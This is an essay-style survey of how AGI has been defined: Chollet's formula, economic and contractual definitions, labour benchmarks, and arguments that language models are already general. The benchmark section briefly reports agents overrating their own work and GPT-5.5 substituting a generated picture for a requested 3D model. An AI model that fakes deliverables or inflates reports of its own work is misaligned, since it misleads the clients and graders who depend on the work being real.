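
### Degrees of generalisation

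Chollet grades systems by how new a situation they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation doesn't generalise at all, because nothing in the game can be new to it.

Local generalisation, which Chollet also calls robustness, covers only new examples of a familiar kind. For example, a program trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs can tell them apart in new photographs. Chollet thought that the neural networks of 2019 had not gone beyond this.

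Broad generalisation is the ability to handle unforeseen situations across a whole category of related tasks without further help from people. A car that could drive itself anywhere would have this ability, and so would a robot that passed the coffee test. Chollet thought that arguably no system had it in 2019.

Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. Chollet's only examples were living things, above all humans, who learn algebra and the piano although evolution prepared them for neither. He used "general intelligence" to mean extreme generalisation over the range of tasks that people can do, and he rejected the idea of unlimited general intelligence.

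These degrees depend on who finds the situation new. If an engineer works out how to solve a type of intelligence-test puzzle and writes the method into a program, the program can solve new puzzles of that type, but the engineer has already done the thinking. So Chollet wants to test a system on tasks that neither it nor its developers have seen. He calls success on such tasks developer-aware generalisation.

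### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the final test differs from the training. In simplified form:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ].

The range of tasks and the value of each task are matters of choice. Skill is a level of performance that counts as good enough. Priors are the relevant information the system has before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. The full formula also averages over the possible courses of training, and any course in which the system fails to reach the required skill adds nothing.

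Chollet measures the last three quantities with Kolmogorov complexity. The definitions of priors and generalisation difficulty both use the shortest program that is good enough at the task. The priors are the fraction of this program that one could derive from the system's initial state. The generalisation difficulty is the fraction that would still be missing given both that initial state and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. If that training program is also good enough in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

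For example, suppose that the shortest good program is 100 bits long, that three systems all reach the required skill, and that value times skill equals 1 for each.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prepared system | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slow learner needs the same lessons several times. Each repetition counts as experience because the information is still new to it, while the quick learner has already absorbed it. The prepared system's developers have built in 95 of the 100 bits. This leaves at most 5 bits for it to work out, so its generalisation difficulty can't be more than 0.05. It has by far the lowest score of the three, though it may have been the best on the first day.

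Chollet's idea of generalisation difficulty also conflicts with the use of Occam's razor. In his example, a program learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. The next point, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes more information than describing the past.

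The example shows only that the shortest rule can fail. If the next point had been −0.2 and labelled false, the short rule would have predicted it correctly, unlike the program that copies the nearest label. Legg and Hutter need only the weaker claim that simple explanations are the best choice on average.

### Objections to the definition

Chollet's formula is no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's, since it uses the same measure of complexity. He hopes for computable approximations and presents the formula mainly as a guide to designing tests. In practice, he recommends comparing systems only when they can learn the same tasks to the same level and start with similar knowledge. The better system is the one that needs less experience. He built a set of visual puzzles, ARC, on these principles.

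He also has to choose which tasks count, and he says so openly. He disagrees with Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale, and argues that a human frame of reference is necessary. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim well too, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but even the fittest person could not survive on Venus. This partly answers Leike and Hutter's problem, because people can argue about which tasks matter to humans, whereas it is hard even to see what a choice of reference machine implies.

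Another objection is that efficient learning is only part of intelligence. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Everyday usage gives some support to both sides. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that people are more likely to call a child gifted for learning fast than for knowing many facts. But someone who needs a lawyer wants one who already knows the law, and will probably call a brilliant lawyer intelligent regardless of how long the lawyer studied.

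The formula gives an odd result for experts. A chess master learning chess gets almost no credit, because the master already has nearly all the relevant information. Chollet would say that one should test the master on an unfamiliar game. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that the formula measures only how well someone can learn. Employers, and people worried about dangerous machines, usually want to know how much someone or something can already do.

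It is also unclear what should count as a prior. Chollet wants to control for innate knowledge of the task, but not for innate ways of learning, because they are the intelligence he wants to measure. He admits that the line between the two is subjective. For example, the brain's machinery for finding its way around a flat surface could count as either. The formula doesn't distinguish between them, since anything in the starting system that helps produce the solution counts as a prior.

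The main attraction of Chollet's definition is that developers find it hard to satisfy by adding training data. But Aguilera Briones adds a practical worry that a definition people apply through one class of puzzles may end up measuring skill at those puzzles.

### Performance and the cost of learning

The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine, and the most extreme case is a giant look-up table. Critics of behavioural tests have long imagined a machine that passes by looking up every answer in a stored list. Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" how an agent works inside, and that a table which led to success in a huge range of environments would count as highly intelligent. They also hold that understanding matters only so far as it improves measurable performance.

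Leike and Hutter prove that a program can, in theory, come as close as one likes to AIXI's score by storing the actions AIXI would take over a long enough initial period, then repeating any one action. This works because later rewards are too small to matter. The program learns nothing. In Chollet's formula, its priors are 1 and its generalisation difficulty is 0, so its score is zero.

For a less extreme case, suppose a company trains a system for the equivalent of thousands of years on the three environments from before, until it scores 0.95 in each. Its universal intelligence is about 0.386. An untrained system loses some reward while it works out each environment, so it averages 0.6 and its universal intelligence is about 0.244. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore ranks the trained system well ahead. In Chollet's formula, the trained system resembles the prepared system that scored 0.05,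 and the untrained system resembles the quick learner.

Legg and Hutter's measure takes learning into account, because an agent that learns slowly collects less reward. They remark that one could call a fast learner "data efficient". But they count only the learning that happens during the test, so the experience an agent needed beforehand is not counted against it. They also refuse to include the amount of computation an agent uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument for ignoring brain size, but it is less convincing for experience, because most people would be more impressed by a child who learned chess in a week than by one who took ten years to play as well.

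They did see that preparation could distort the results of a test. If an examiner presents environments in order from the shortest program to the longest, an agent might learn the order and anticipate the next environment, so they suggested resetting the agent between environments. A reset removes what the agent learned during the test, but not what developers put in beforehand. Since the shortest programs carry by far the most weight, developers could get most of the available score by training a system on those.

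The two definitions agree more closely when there has been less preparation for the environments. If nobody could have prepared for them, an agent can do well on Legg and Hutter's measure only by learning quickly, which Chollet's definition also rewards.

Chollet's measure counts only information that is relevant to the task, so a language model could score well even though it has read more text than a person could in many lifetimes. If a model learns a truly new game from three examples, the millions of recipes and court judgments in its training barely lower its score. If the training included thousands of similar games, the same performance would score much lower. Applying the definition to a language model therefore requires knowing how much of its training was relevant to the task, which even the model's developers can seldom determine.

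## Definitions by economic value, 2005 to 2026

Economic definitions of AGI measure how much paid work a system can do, so applying them doesn't require knowing how much of its training was relevant to that work. Similarly, an employer hiring a translator seldom asks how long the translator took to learn Portuguese.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed the best-known early definition of this kind in 2005. He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) lists it as more demanding than Goertzel's robot student test. One reason is that many jobs are physical. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include computer programmer, financial examiner and receptionist, but also housekeeping cleaner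 and roofer's helper.

"Acceptably" is a modest standard, since most employees meet it without being the best at their jobs. Engineers could raise the fraction by building a separate machine for each job. Nilsson argued that researchers should instead build systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, but the fraction alone doesn't show which approach engineers have taken.

### The OpenAI charter

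In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most of the terms in this definition are open to interpretation.

The phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's definition excludes tools. If an accountant uses a language model at every step of an audit and finishes in half the time, the model has created a lot of economic value, but the accountant is still doing the job. The phrase also excludes a system that must ask permission before each step, however capable it is. OpenAI did not specify how much autonomy is enough.

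"Outperform humans" is stricter than Nilsson's standard, because it excludes a machine that does every job exactly as well as people do. It is unclear which humans OpenAI meant, and whether price and speed count. For example, a translation program that is slightly worse than a good translator but costs a thousandth as much outperforms the translator only on price. OpenAI has not kept to the strict version. Fortune (2025) gives OpenAI's public definition as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human", which requires only equal performance and leaves out physical work.

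What counts as "most" work depends on whether it is measured by jobs or by wages. In an economy with 60 clerks who earn $20,000 each and 40 surgeons who earn $100,000 each, machines that outperformed only the clerks would outperform people in 60 percent of the jobs, but those jobs earn only 23 percent of the wages.

Read literally, "economically valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing, so a language model without a robot body would have trouble qualifying as AGI. It is less clear whether the phrase includes unpaid work, such as a parent caring for a child, which a nanny would be paid to do.

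OpenAI has also described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. This definition is based on intelligence rather than economic value, so a very intelligent system that could not do manual work might meet it and still fail the charter's definition.

### The contracts with Microsoft

The definition mattered more in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, which has invested over $13 billion in the company since 2019, than it did as a description of OpenAI's mission. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording from the first announcement, in which OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of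 AGI was just revealed* (2026), it uses the charter's definition almost word for word, except that it refers to "a highly autonomous system" in the singular.

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from its own declaration of AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would make one too early.

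Under a later agreement, from 2023, OpenAI would reportedly reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The news site The Information described documents containing these terms in December 2024. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* explains that this condition was added to the requirement to outperform humans, and notes that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029.

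A profit threshold is more concrete than "most economically valuable work", although someone would still have to estimate what the systems could earn. But profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Saudi Aramco earned more than $100 billion in 2022 by selling oil. And if several companies developed equally capable AI systems and competed on price, they might all earn little, however intelligent the systems were.

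On October 28, 2025, the companies replaced OpenAI's sole judgment with a panel. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced, independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Several terms depended on the result:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, including the exclusive right to offer programmers access to the models through its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.
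- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 regardless and now cover models developed after AGI. The announcement contained no test for the panel to apply.

The panel never became important. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. The payments apparently no longer depended on AGI when OpenAI's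 president, Greg Brockman, spoke about it at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that September.

The companies had tried the charter's wording, a sum of money and a panel of experts before they settled on dates. This is some evidence against the claim that an economic definition is easy to check, because both companies had good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake. They may have had other reasons for the change, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers.

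### Freelance projects and professional tasks

Researchers have had more success measuring parts of the economic criterion. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients on the platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The freelancers reported an average of 28.9 hours of work per project (median 11.5) and an average price of $633.

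An AI agent received the client's brief and the same input files as the freelancer. Three people compared its work with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Manus, the best of six agents in October 2025, had a rate of 2.5 percent, equivalent to six projects. These were cheap on average, together worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent of the total value.

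Many of the failures were basic. Nearly 18 percent of the agents' submissions had corrupted or unusable files, and 36 percent were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client had ordered eight minutes. The agents did better at sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts.

OpenAI's own test produced much more favourable results in the same month. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mainly digital occupations with high total wages, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5 percent of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a price quotation that meets World Health Organization standards. Other experts in the occupation then ranked a model's work and a professional's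 without knowing which was which. On a subset of 220 tasks, they judged the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as the professional's or better 47.6 percent of the time.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 real freelance projects | 1,320 tasks that professionals wrote |
| Typical product | Designs, 3D models, video, audio | Documents, spreadsheets, slides |
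| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Best result, October 2025 | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| Best result, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

The figures for February 2026 come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). At that time, models equalled or beat professionals at most of the work sampled in GDPval, but failed at nearly all of the work sampled in the Remote Labor Index.

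Brand and Burnham attribute the gap partly to the longer projects and partly to the models' weakness with images, sound and video. The second explanation looks better. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the Remote Labor Index, reported in its 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, that the models' success rate did not fall on projects that take humans longer. The models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or try out a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

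Both tests also show how much the results depend on checking the work. Patwardhan and colleagues found black squares in over half the PDF files that GPT-5 produced. The squares disappeared once they told the model to inspect its work. With that instruction and a harness that chose the best of four attempts, graders preferred GPT-5's work about 5 percentage points more often. So part of the problem was that GPT-5 did not reliably do work it was already capable of. For the 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent to criticise the first one's work as a demanding client would, because the working agents tended to overrate their own work.

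The update also changed the harness in other ways. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, while the new ones had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. Under the new conditions, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, against 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Some of the increase since 2025 therefore comes from the extra time and software, but these three models ran under much the same conditions, and the highest score was still two and a half times the lowest.

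By November 2026 the rate was far higher. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9 percent for its predecessor Fable 5.1, 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The ranking depends on the kind of work. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9 percent, compared with 51.4 percent for Fable 5.2.

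Human judgment remains a weak point in all such scores. The judges of the Remote Labor Index agreed with one another 94 percent of the time in 2025, but agreement was easy because almost all the work failed. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves. GDPval's graders, who had closer comparisons to make, agreed 71 percent of the time. Automated judges are worse. One built by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures from the model. It used an image generator to make a good-looking picture instead, and a judge had to open the 3D model to see that it was crude and misshapen.

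### Paid work as a measure of generality

The main advantage of the economic criterion is that people can apply it without agreeing about minds. A client can reject a floor plan that does not match the building without judging whether the system that drew it understands architecture. The criterion also partly accounts for reliability, since a corrupted file is worthless however skilled the work in it.

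Both tests cover only part of a job. They give the system everything it needs at the start and accept one final submission, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is, ask colleagues, and adapt when the client changes the plan. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. Brand and Burnham expect that if systems score highly, professionals will delegate more and spend more time planning and checking, as programmers already do.

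Delegating tasks to a system can be worthwhile long before it is highly autonomous. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours, checking a model's attempt takes one, and half the attempts are good enough. An expert who tries the model first and redoes the failures spends an average of four and a half hours per task. This saves over a third of the expert's time, but the model can't replace the expert, because someone has to identify the failed attempts and redo them.

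Counting the workers whom machines have replaced would avoid these limits, but it would be a slow measure. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. A machine might be able to do most jobs long before employers use it for them.

The criterion also leaves out much of what people use their intelligence for outside paid work. People are still intelligent after they retire, and consoling a friend or settling a quarrel between children takes abilities that a definition of general intelligence should probably include. The existing tests are narrower still. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical labour, work in teams and projects that require contact with the client, so a perfect score would not show that a system could do the work of Nilsson's cleaner, roofer's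 helper or receptionist.

Another problem is that "most economically valuable work" changes over time. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, so autonomous ploughs and harvesters would have nearly satisfied the charter's definition then, though they would fall far short of it today. Automation causes part of this change, because work becomes cheaper once machines can do it, and people move to other work. In a contribution published by the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that measuring human-level abilities in AI will predict its usefulness, because a new technology often transforms a whole process rather than simply taking over the human's part in it. Tractors, for example, replaced horses without being able to do most of what a horse can do.

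Researchers can keep the standard from changing by fixing the list of tasks, as Mazeika and colleagues did. They also propose tracking the falling cost of completing the same 240 projects, much as statisticians track the price of a basket of groceries. But a fixed list becomes outdated as the work people pay for changes.

The most serious objection to defining general intelligence by economic value is that a large collection of narrow skills could satisfy the definition. The plural "systems" in the charter might allow one machine per occupation. Mazeika and colleagues reply with the example of the calculator, which replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but could not do the jobs those people took next. They argue that an AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting", meaning without being fitted too closely to the test, would probably have many general human abilities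 and so could take on new jobs as they arose.

That condition is hard to verify. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private, which stops developers from training on the answers, but developers can still train a model on thousands of other logos, floor plans and ring designs. Success would then show only what Chollet calls local generalisation. Success at a job that did not exist when training ended would be better evidence, especially if the system had to learn it from an employer over several weeks, as a new employee does. Such a test would distinguish Nilsson's teachable machine, which would pass, from a collection of separate programs, which would fail.

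## Claims that language models are already general, 2023 to 2026

A single language model can do many different tasks, so it fits badly into the old division between narrow and general AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 contrasted software that beats people at specific tasks with future machines that could "substitute for humans across the board". Every system at the time belonged to the first group. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) points out that developers trained landmark systems such as AlexNet (an image classifier), AlphaGo and AlphaFold (a protein-structure program) for one particular purpose each.

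Developers trained language models for one purpose too, to predict text. But the text they used contains translations, sums, recipes, legal arguments and computer programs. A model predicts what follows "the French for umbrella is" better if it has learned some French, and predicts the next line of a program better if it has learned something about programming. So training on one task produced some competence in many others, including ones the developers never thought of.

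### Sparks of AGI

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), this was the first paper to claim explicitly that language models have a form of general intelligence. OpenAI had given the group access to an early development version of GPT-4. The group assumed that the model might have been trained on any existing benchmark, so they mostly invented their own tasks and examined the replies.

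For the 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", researchers at Microsoft asked an early version of GPT-4 to prove, in rhyme, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They also asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three, with the laptop on top. Although this version handled only text, they asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. The drawing was crude but recognisable. The researchers then deleted the horn from the code, changed other parts of it and asked the model to restore the horn. The model put it on the head, which is hard to explain as copying because it had to work out which lines of code drew the head.

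Bubeck and colleagues took their definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. It describes a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. GPT-4 had clear gaps by this definition. The group acknowledged that it planned poorly and could not keep learning after its training ended. It also made elementary mistakes, such as giving 88 as the answer to 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, which is 92.

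Critics objected that the evidence was anecdotal. The group presented a selection of striking replies, with no fixed scoring rule for most of them and no count of the attempts that failed. It called its own approach somewhat subjective and informal. Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests because OpenAI never released that version of the model. OpenAI also kept the training data secret, so nobody could check how closely an invented task resembled something in that data.

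The secrecy about GPT-4's training data matters a great deal for claims about transfer, because no one can apply Chollet's definition without knowing what a system has already seen. It matters less for claims about breadth, because whatever GPT-4 had read, the same system wrote the proof, explained how to stack the eggs and drew the unicorn, and no earlier program had shown a similar range.

### The argument that AGI had already arrived

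Later that year Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford and former research director at Google, went much further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that ChatGPT and its rivals had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, and that people would eventually see these models as they now see ENIAC, the 1945 machine that counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people could program it for many different jobs.

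They found generality in five respects: the topics a model covers, the tasks it performs, the kinds of input it handles (text, images, sound), the languages it speaks, and what they call "instructability". The last is the most important to their argument. A user can describe a new task in the prompt, with or without a few examples, and the model will attempt it, which is known as in-context learning. In one prompt, they define the made-up word "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters, and ask for some. "Love" and "hate" would be a correct answer. By contrast, a network trained on several specific tasks can do only those tasks.

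Agüera y Arcas and Norvig attribute other people's reluctance to accept this to doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of intelligence, a wish to keep humans special, and worries about the economy. They share some of the doubts about tests. We can assume that a person who passes a law exam is competent at related work, but developers may have tuned a model to the exam's type of question. They disagree with critics who require an AGI to work in a certain way inside, for example by manipulating symbols. They argue that a system's construction is irrelevant if it passes a well-made test, and that critics should improve any test that isn't good enough. Marcus (2023) rejected their claim a week after it appeared, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*.

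The comparison with ENIAC is of limited help, because a slow computer that runs a program correctly gets the same answer as a fast one. The chatbots of 2023 would attempt nearly any request but often got the answer wrong, so their generality was partly in what they would try. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that the models invented citations and made arithmetic mistakes, and they say that fixing every flaw would require a superintelligence. That may be so, but a model could get simple sums right and still have many other flaws.

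### Is language "AGI-complete"?

In September 2026 Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in a shorter version of the argument, that language is an "AGI-complete" task. Computer scientists call a problem complete for a class of problems if a method for solving it could be adapted to solve all the others. On this view, a machine that masters language also gains a much broader ability, because predicting text takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. This fits his general view of intelligence. The Poggio Lab at MIT, introducing an interview with him, summarises his book *What Is Intelligence?* as arguing that intelligence is prediction, whatever does the predicting.

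Musser points out that language doesn't have this role in people. Brain damage can leave someone unable to speak or understand words but still able to play chess, do mathematics and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models are different, because their linguistic and reasoning abilities aren't cleanly separated. The models can also call on other programs where they are weak. Even if he is right, the human case doesn't support him, and the argument has to rest on what the models can do.

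He also told Musser that once a model has language, there is no fixed list of the requests it can take, so its uses are "open-ended". This is true, and a big change from the General Problem Solver, which could start only after someone had translated a puzzle into its special vocabulary. A language model can take the missionaries and cannibals puzzle as the magazine printed it. But a system can accept every request and satisfy few of them. A Magic 8 Ball, the toy that displays one of twenty stock answers when shaken, accepts any yes-or-no question. To show that a model is general, one also needs evidence that it usually succeeds at requests nobody prepared it for.

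"Mastering" language is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean predicting text perfectly or just conversing fluently. Perfect prediction would probably require almost every human intellectual ability. For example, a perfect predictor that had read the first half of a new mathematical proof would have to continue it as well as the mathematician did. No model predicts text that well. Models could converse fluently while they were still failing at simple sums, so fluency doesn't guarantee other intellectual abilities. Language may well be AGI-complete in the first sense, but a model's fluency doesn't show that it has mastered language in that sense.

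### DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's researchers accepted that generality is essential to AGI but thought Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had left out performance. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, argue that a model which can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet good enough for its generality to count as AGI. Shane Legg was one of them. They compared nine existing definitions and drew up six principles for a better one:

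- It should concern what a system can do, and ignore how the system does it. An AGI therefore need not be conscious or think like a person.
- It should measure both generality and performance.
- It should require cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
- It should count what a system is capable of, even if nobody has put the system to use.
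- It should rely on tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score.
- It should describe stages on the way to AGI and not just an endpoint.

The result is a grid, with performance in the rows and generality in the columns.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
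| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
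| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | None in 2023 (this would be superintelligence) |

Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso". From level 2 upward, the percentiles compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is measured against that of fluent, literate adults. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore classed the chatbots as Emerging AGI overall.

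Under this arrangement, part of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is about which level people mean. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging AGI and the one in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional AGI. They think most other definitions correspond roughly to Competent AGI.

A system's overall level is the one it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues deliberately leave open which tasks to include and how many count as most, though they expect the share to be very high but below 100 percent. The choice can change a model's level considerably. Suppose a model takes a test of ten tasks and performs at the 99th percentile on four of them, the 92nd on two, the 60th on three and the 10th on one. If "most" means more than half, the model is an Expert AGI. If it means nine out of ten, the model is Competent, and if it means all ten, the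 model is Emerging.

The list of tasks matters even more when placing a human on the grid. A good accountant is far worse than the median surgeon at planning surgery, and far worse than the median translator at translating Korean. Almost every adult is at best an Emerging general intelligence if the list contains many specialised skills, but an average adult is around the border of Competent if it contains only things that nearly all adults do. Morris and colleagues offered no benchmark to settle this. In the framework that followed in 2026, Burnell and colleagues still found that existing tests did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people, so placing a current model on the grid remains a matter of judgment.

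### Degrees of generality

The grid has six levels of performance but only two of generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone who wants to forecast a system's effects needs to know how general it is. They propose a scale of six:

- G.0: no ability in any domain.
- G.1: mastery of one task, with no transfer even to close relatives. AlphaGo is at this level.
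- G.2: mastery of a set of closely related tasks. Waymo's self-driving car is here, because driving combines many tasks.
- G.3: success in several domains that call on different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet here.
- G.4: success in the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: success at every human cognitive task.

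This improves on DeepMind's grid for systems in the middle. The grid classes both AlphaGo and a self-driving car as narrow, although the car has to do many more kinds of thing. The new scale is coarser where the dispute about AGI is most intense. It gives the same grade to ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate a computer and carry out long sequences of actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record the difference on their other three scales, which measure a system's autonomy, the complexity of its goals and its power to affect its surroundings.

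The scale also never specifies how well a system must do in a domain for its work to count as "successful", which is the problem DeepMind's grid was meant to solve. A lenient judge could put the chatbots of 2023 at G.4, and no human being is at G.5.

### The comment in Nature

The best argument that AGI is already here is based on the fact that no human could meet such a standard. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment that Nature published in February, makes this argument. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher at the University of California San Diego, and his three co-authors work on machine learning, linguistics and the philosophy of AI.

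They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. As Erika Johnson explains in the university's account of the comment, this requires both breadth, or ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance within those domains. They then remove requirements that individual people don't meet. A cardiologist who can't read music and sometimes misremembers a dose is still generally intelligent, so general intelligence can't require mastering every subject or never making mistakes. They argue that it also doesn't require a humanlike mind or abilities beyond the human level. Under these criteria, a language model is compared with one person, and the model is competent in far more subjects than any person is.

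They sort the evidence into three increasingly demanding tiers. The first is the Turing-test level, which includes ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They conclude that the leading models have reached the first two tiers and point out that hardly any humans reach the third.

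They also answer several objections, some more convincingly than others. They respond to the complaint that models act only when a user prompts them by saying that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers, would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. They respond to the complaint that models have no bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objects that their position on bodies is inconsistent. He argues that if general intelligence means doing almost everything humans can do, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body, it is odd to call the demand for a body a human-centred bias. DeepMind's principles avoid this problem by excluding physical tasks.

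### Behaviour and what produces it

Chen and colleagues argue that people judge whether others understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that the two cases are different. Nobody fully knows how the human mind produces its behaviour, and intelligence is the only explanation available. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting text, which in Vannacci's view explains their behaviour without reference to intelligence.

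This argument would rule out every computer, however capable. Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but says that establishing it would take behaviour that the system's known mechanism can't fully explain, and a computer's mechanism explains everything it does. The same standard would exclude people if neuroscientists ever explained the brain, as would the "just computation" argument that Brooks observed. Knowing that a model predicts text also leaves most of its behaviour unexplained, including which problems it will solve.

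The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better argument in the discussion at Daily Nous. He accepts that people infer intelligence from behaviour, but says a good inference uses all the available evidence, including where the behaviour came from. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but would have to look more closely if they knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations. Similarly, fluent answers are weaker evidence of intelligence when they come from a system that engineers trained to produce humanlike text.

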